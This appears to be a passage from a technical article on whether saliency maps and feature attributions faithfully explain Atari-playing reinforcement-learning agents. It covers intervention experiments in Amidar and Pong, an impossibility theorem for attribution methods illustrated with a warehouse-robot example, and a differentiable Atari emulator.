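In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. Every change reduced the agent's reward, by varying amounts, usually because the agent died early. But the score's saliency over time was almost the same as in normal play. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

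The maps therefore correctly showed that the display influenced the agent, but not how it did so or when it would get the agent killed. The result also complicates an interpretation by Huber and colleagues. None of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted the score, while all the other methods regularly did, and they took this as a sign that SARFA leaves out features that affect only the state's value. That may be true of their agents, but in Amidar the score display also affected behaviour.

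The last experiment tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship between distance and saliency was weak, and its direction varied between enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, distance had practically no effect on saliency. Plotting the recorded data would have been enough to cast doubt on the claim, without any intervention.

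The agents in these experiments learned with A2C, which optimises a policy directly. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary, since they were testing a way of reasoning from maps. That reasoning is no safer for a DQN, and probably less safe, because a map of an action value also reflects the value of the state. But the particular findings may not carry over to DQNs. Beylier and colleagues found that DQNs come to rely on Breakout's bricks much more heavily than A2C agents do, so a DQN might well respond differently to a shifted tunnel.

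### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes importance maps that looked right but still misled people. In Pong, the maps of trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a person would expect of a competent player.

The problem appeared in a readable agent built from object positions and a decision tree. In one state, the tree chose the agent's move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The shortcut works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6 per cent.

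To test whether neural networks used the same shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it play as usual. Agents that had won comfortably in the normal game now scored about as badly as a random player. These agents had learned with PPO, but the study reports similar drops for DQNs. A DQN that easily beat its opponent in the original game could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

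The task was still possible. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the readable agent's inputs and retrained the agent, it could play both versions of the game.

A screen without an opponent is unfamiliar to these networks, and that unfamiliarity, rather than reliance on the paddle, may explain part of the collapse. Delfosse and colleagues also included a fairer test, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. They say the results of both tests call the faithfulness of the maps into question, but the DQN results they describe come from the test with the hidden opponent.

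The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they did not show how the agent used it. An agent that tracks the ball and watches its opponent could produce a map with three bright objects, but so could one that tracks the opponent's paddle because the paddle moves with the ball. Only an intervention that makes the ball and paddle move independently can distinguish these agents.

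Others had already suspected the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues describe as previously unknown. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) trained Pong agents against an opponent that always tracked the ball, and suggested that the agents also used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) cites earlier work in which a small change to the opponent's behaviour could completely confuse a DQN. The 2022 paper proposes changing the opponent during training so that the agent has to learn the game itself.

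### An impossibility theorem

Perhaps better attribution methods would make such experiments unnecessary. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods cannot do this. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the whole change from the baseline, as Shapley's efficiency condition requires.
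- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which their supporters usually present as advantages.

Suppose two warehouse robots differ only in how the gap in value between delivering and recharging depends on the battery level. At the current distance, their gaps are as follows, and each gap changes linearly between the points.

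| Battery charge | Gap for Robot A | Gap for Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Both robots deliver at a charge of 0.9. With a baseline of 0.5, any complete and linear method gives the battery a score of 0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6 for both robots. A supervisor would probably conclude that a fuller battery makes delivering more attractive. That is true of Robot A, but Robot B starts recharging when its charge goes above 0.975.

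The score correctly accounts for the difference in output between a charge of 0.5 and a charge of 0.9. It contains no information about the slope at 0.9, because a neural network's output can curve between those two charges. More generally, the theorem shows that for any score and any two ways the output might behave near the current input, there are models that behave in those two ways and share that score.

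The result assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the range in question, as 0.5 lies outside the range from 0.8 to 1.0. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Networks of rectified linear units easily meet this second requirement, and both the action values and the gaps of a DQN come from such a network. Linear models do not meet it, which is why the linear robot's scores were safe to read as slopes. The formal result covers continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

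They state the conclusion in terms of a statistical test. Suppose the supervisor has some rule for deciding from the scores whether a higher charge would lower the gap. Let the sensitivity be the rule's chance of raising the alarm when the gap would fall, and the specificity its chance of staying silent when the gap would rise, each for the worst possible model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

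Someone who ignores the robot and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. Without further knowledge about the model, the scores cannot guarantee anything better.

This worst-case result doesn't show how often real networks behave like Robot B, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the networks was an agent, but there is no obvious reason to expect a DQN to be easier to explain.

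The theorem does not rule out attributions that are faithful for other interventions. Completeness guarantees one correct prediction, which is how much the output changes when all the features move to the baseline together. The theorem also does not apply to plain gradients, which are reliable for very small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a solution, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then test the model for it directly. To learn whether a higher charge would change the robot's action, the supervisor can run the model with the charge set to 0.91, 0.92 and so on up to 1.0. Robot B's action changes at 0.98, so the supervisor can answer the question without an attribution.

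They calculate how many runs such a test needs when there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and a tester wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when a single feature moves by up to 0.05. Each random reading then has at least a 40 per cent chance of revealing the change, so five readings have at least a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁵). For ten features that can change together, their example needs about 20,000 runs. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so this brute-force approach suits questions about a few inputs or objects, not a search through all the pixels of a screen. People also seldom know a useful limit on how fast a trained DQN's values can change.

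### Test systems with a known mechanism

Every test so far compares an explanation with an agent's behaviour, because nobody knows in detail how a trained network reaches its outputs. A tester who knew the true mechanism could mark an explanation right or wrong. Greydanus and colleagues had this knowledge in a small way, since they had added the hint pixels to the screen and so knew what the imitating agents were using.

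In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rewrote the Atari 2600 console, including its processor, memory and graphics chip, as a program through which a computer can calculate gradients. They made two independent versions, and both matched an established emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 games they tested. A researcher can therefore ask which byte of a game's code or memory is responsible for a pixel and compare the answer with the console's known wiring.

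A digital machine has no useful gradients because its operations jump from one whole number to another. The rewritten console runs exactly like the original but uses smooth approximations to calculate gradients. The choice of approximation matters a great deal. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon by changing a whole-number position, so an ordinary gradient from the screen to the joystick is exactly zero, which would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect on the screen. With a smooth approximation of the position, the gradient falls entirely on the cannon, and it correctly has opposite signs for left and right and is zero for up and down.

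A greedy policy's choice has the same kind of jump. The console example confirms, on a complicated system with a known answer, that a zero gradient across such a jump is no evidence that an input is irrelevant. Maier and colleagues could tell that their approximation was good because they already knew what the joystick does, but for a DQN there is no known answer to check an approximation against.

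They say they have not yet ranked any attribution methods or studied a learned agent. Only the console's mechanism is known, so a method that correctly traces a pixel back to a byte of memory could still fail on a trained network. The console could also help by letting researchers change a single byte, such as the one that stores the ball's position, and have the game draw a proper screen for the agent. To grade an explanation of the agent's own computation, researchers would need a network whose mechanism is also known, such as one built by hand to follow a stated rule.
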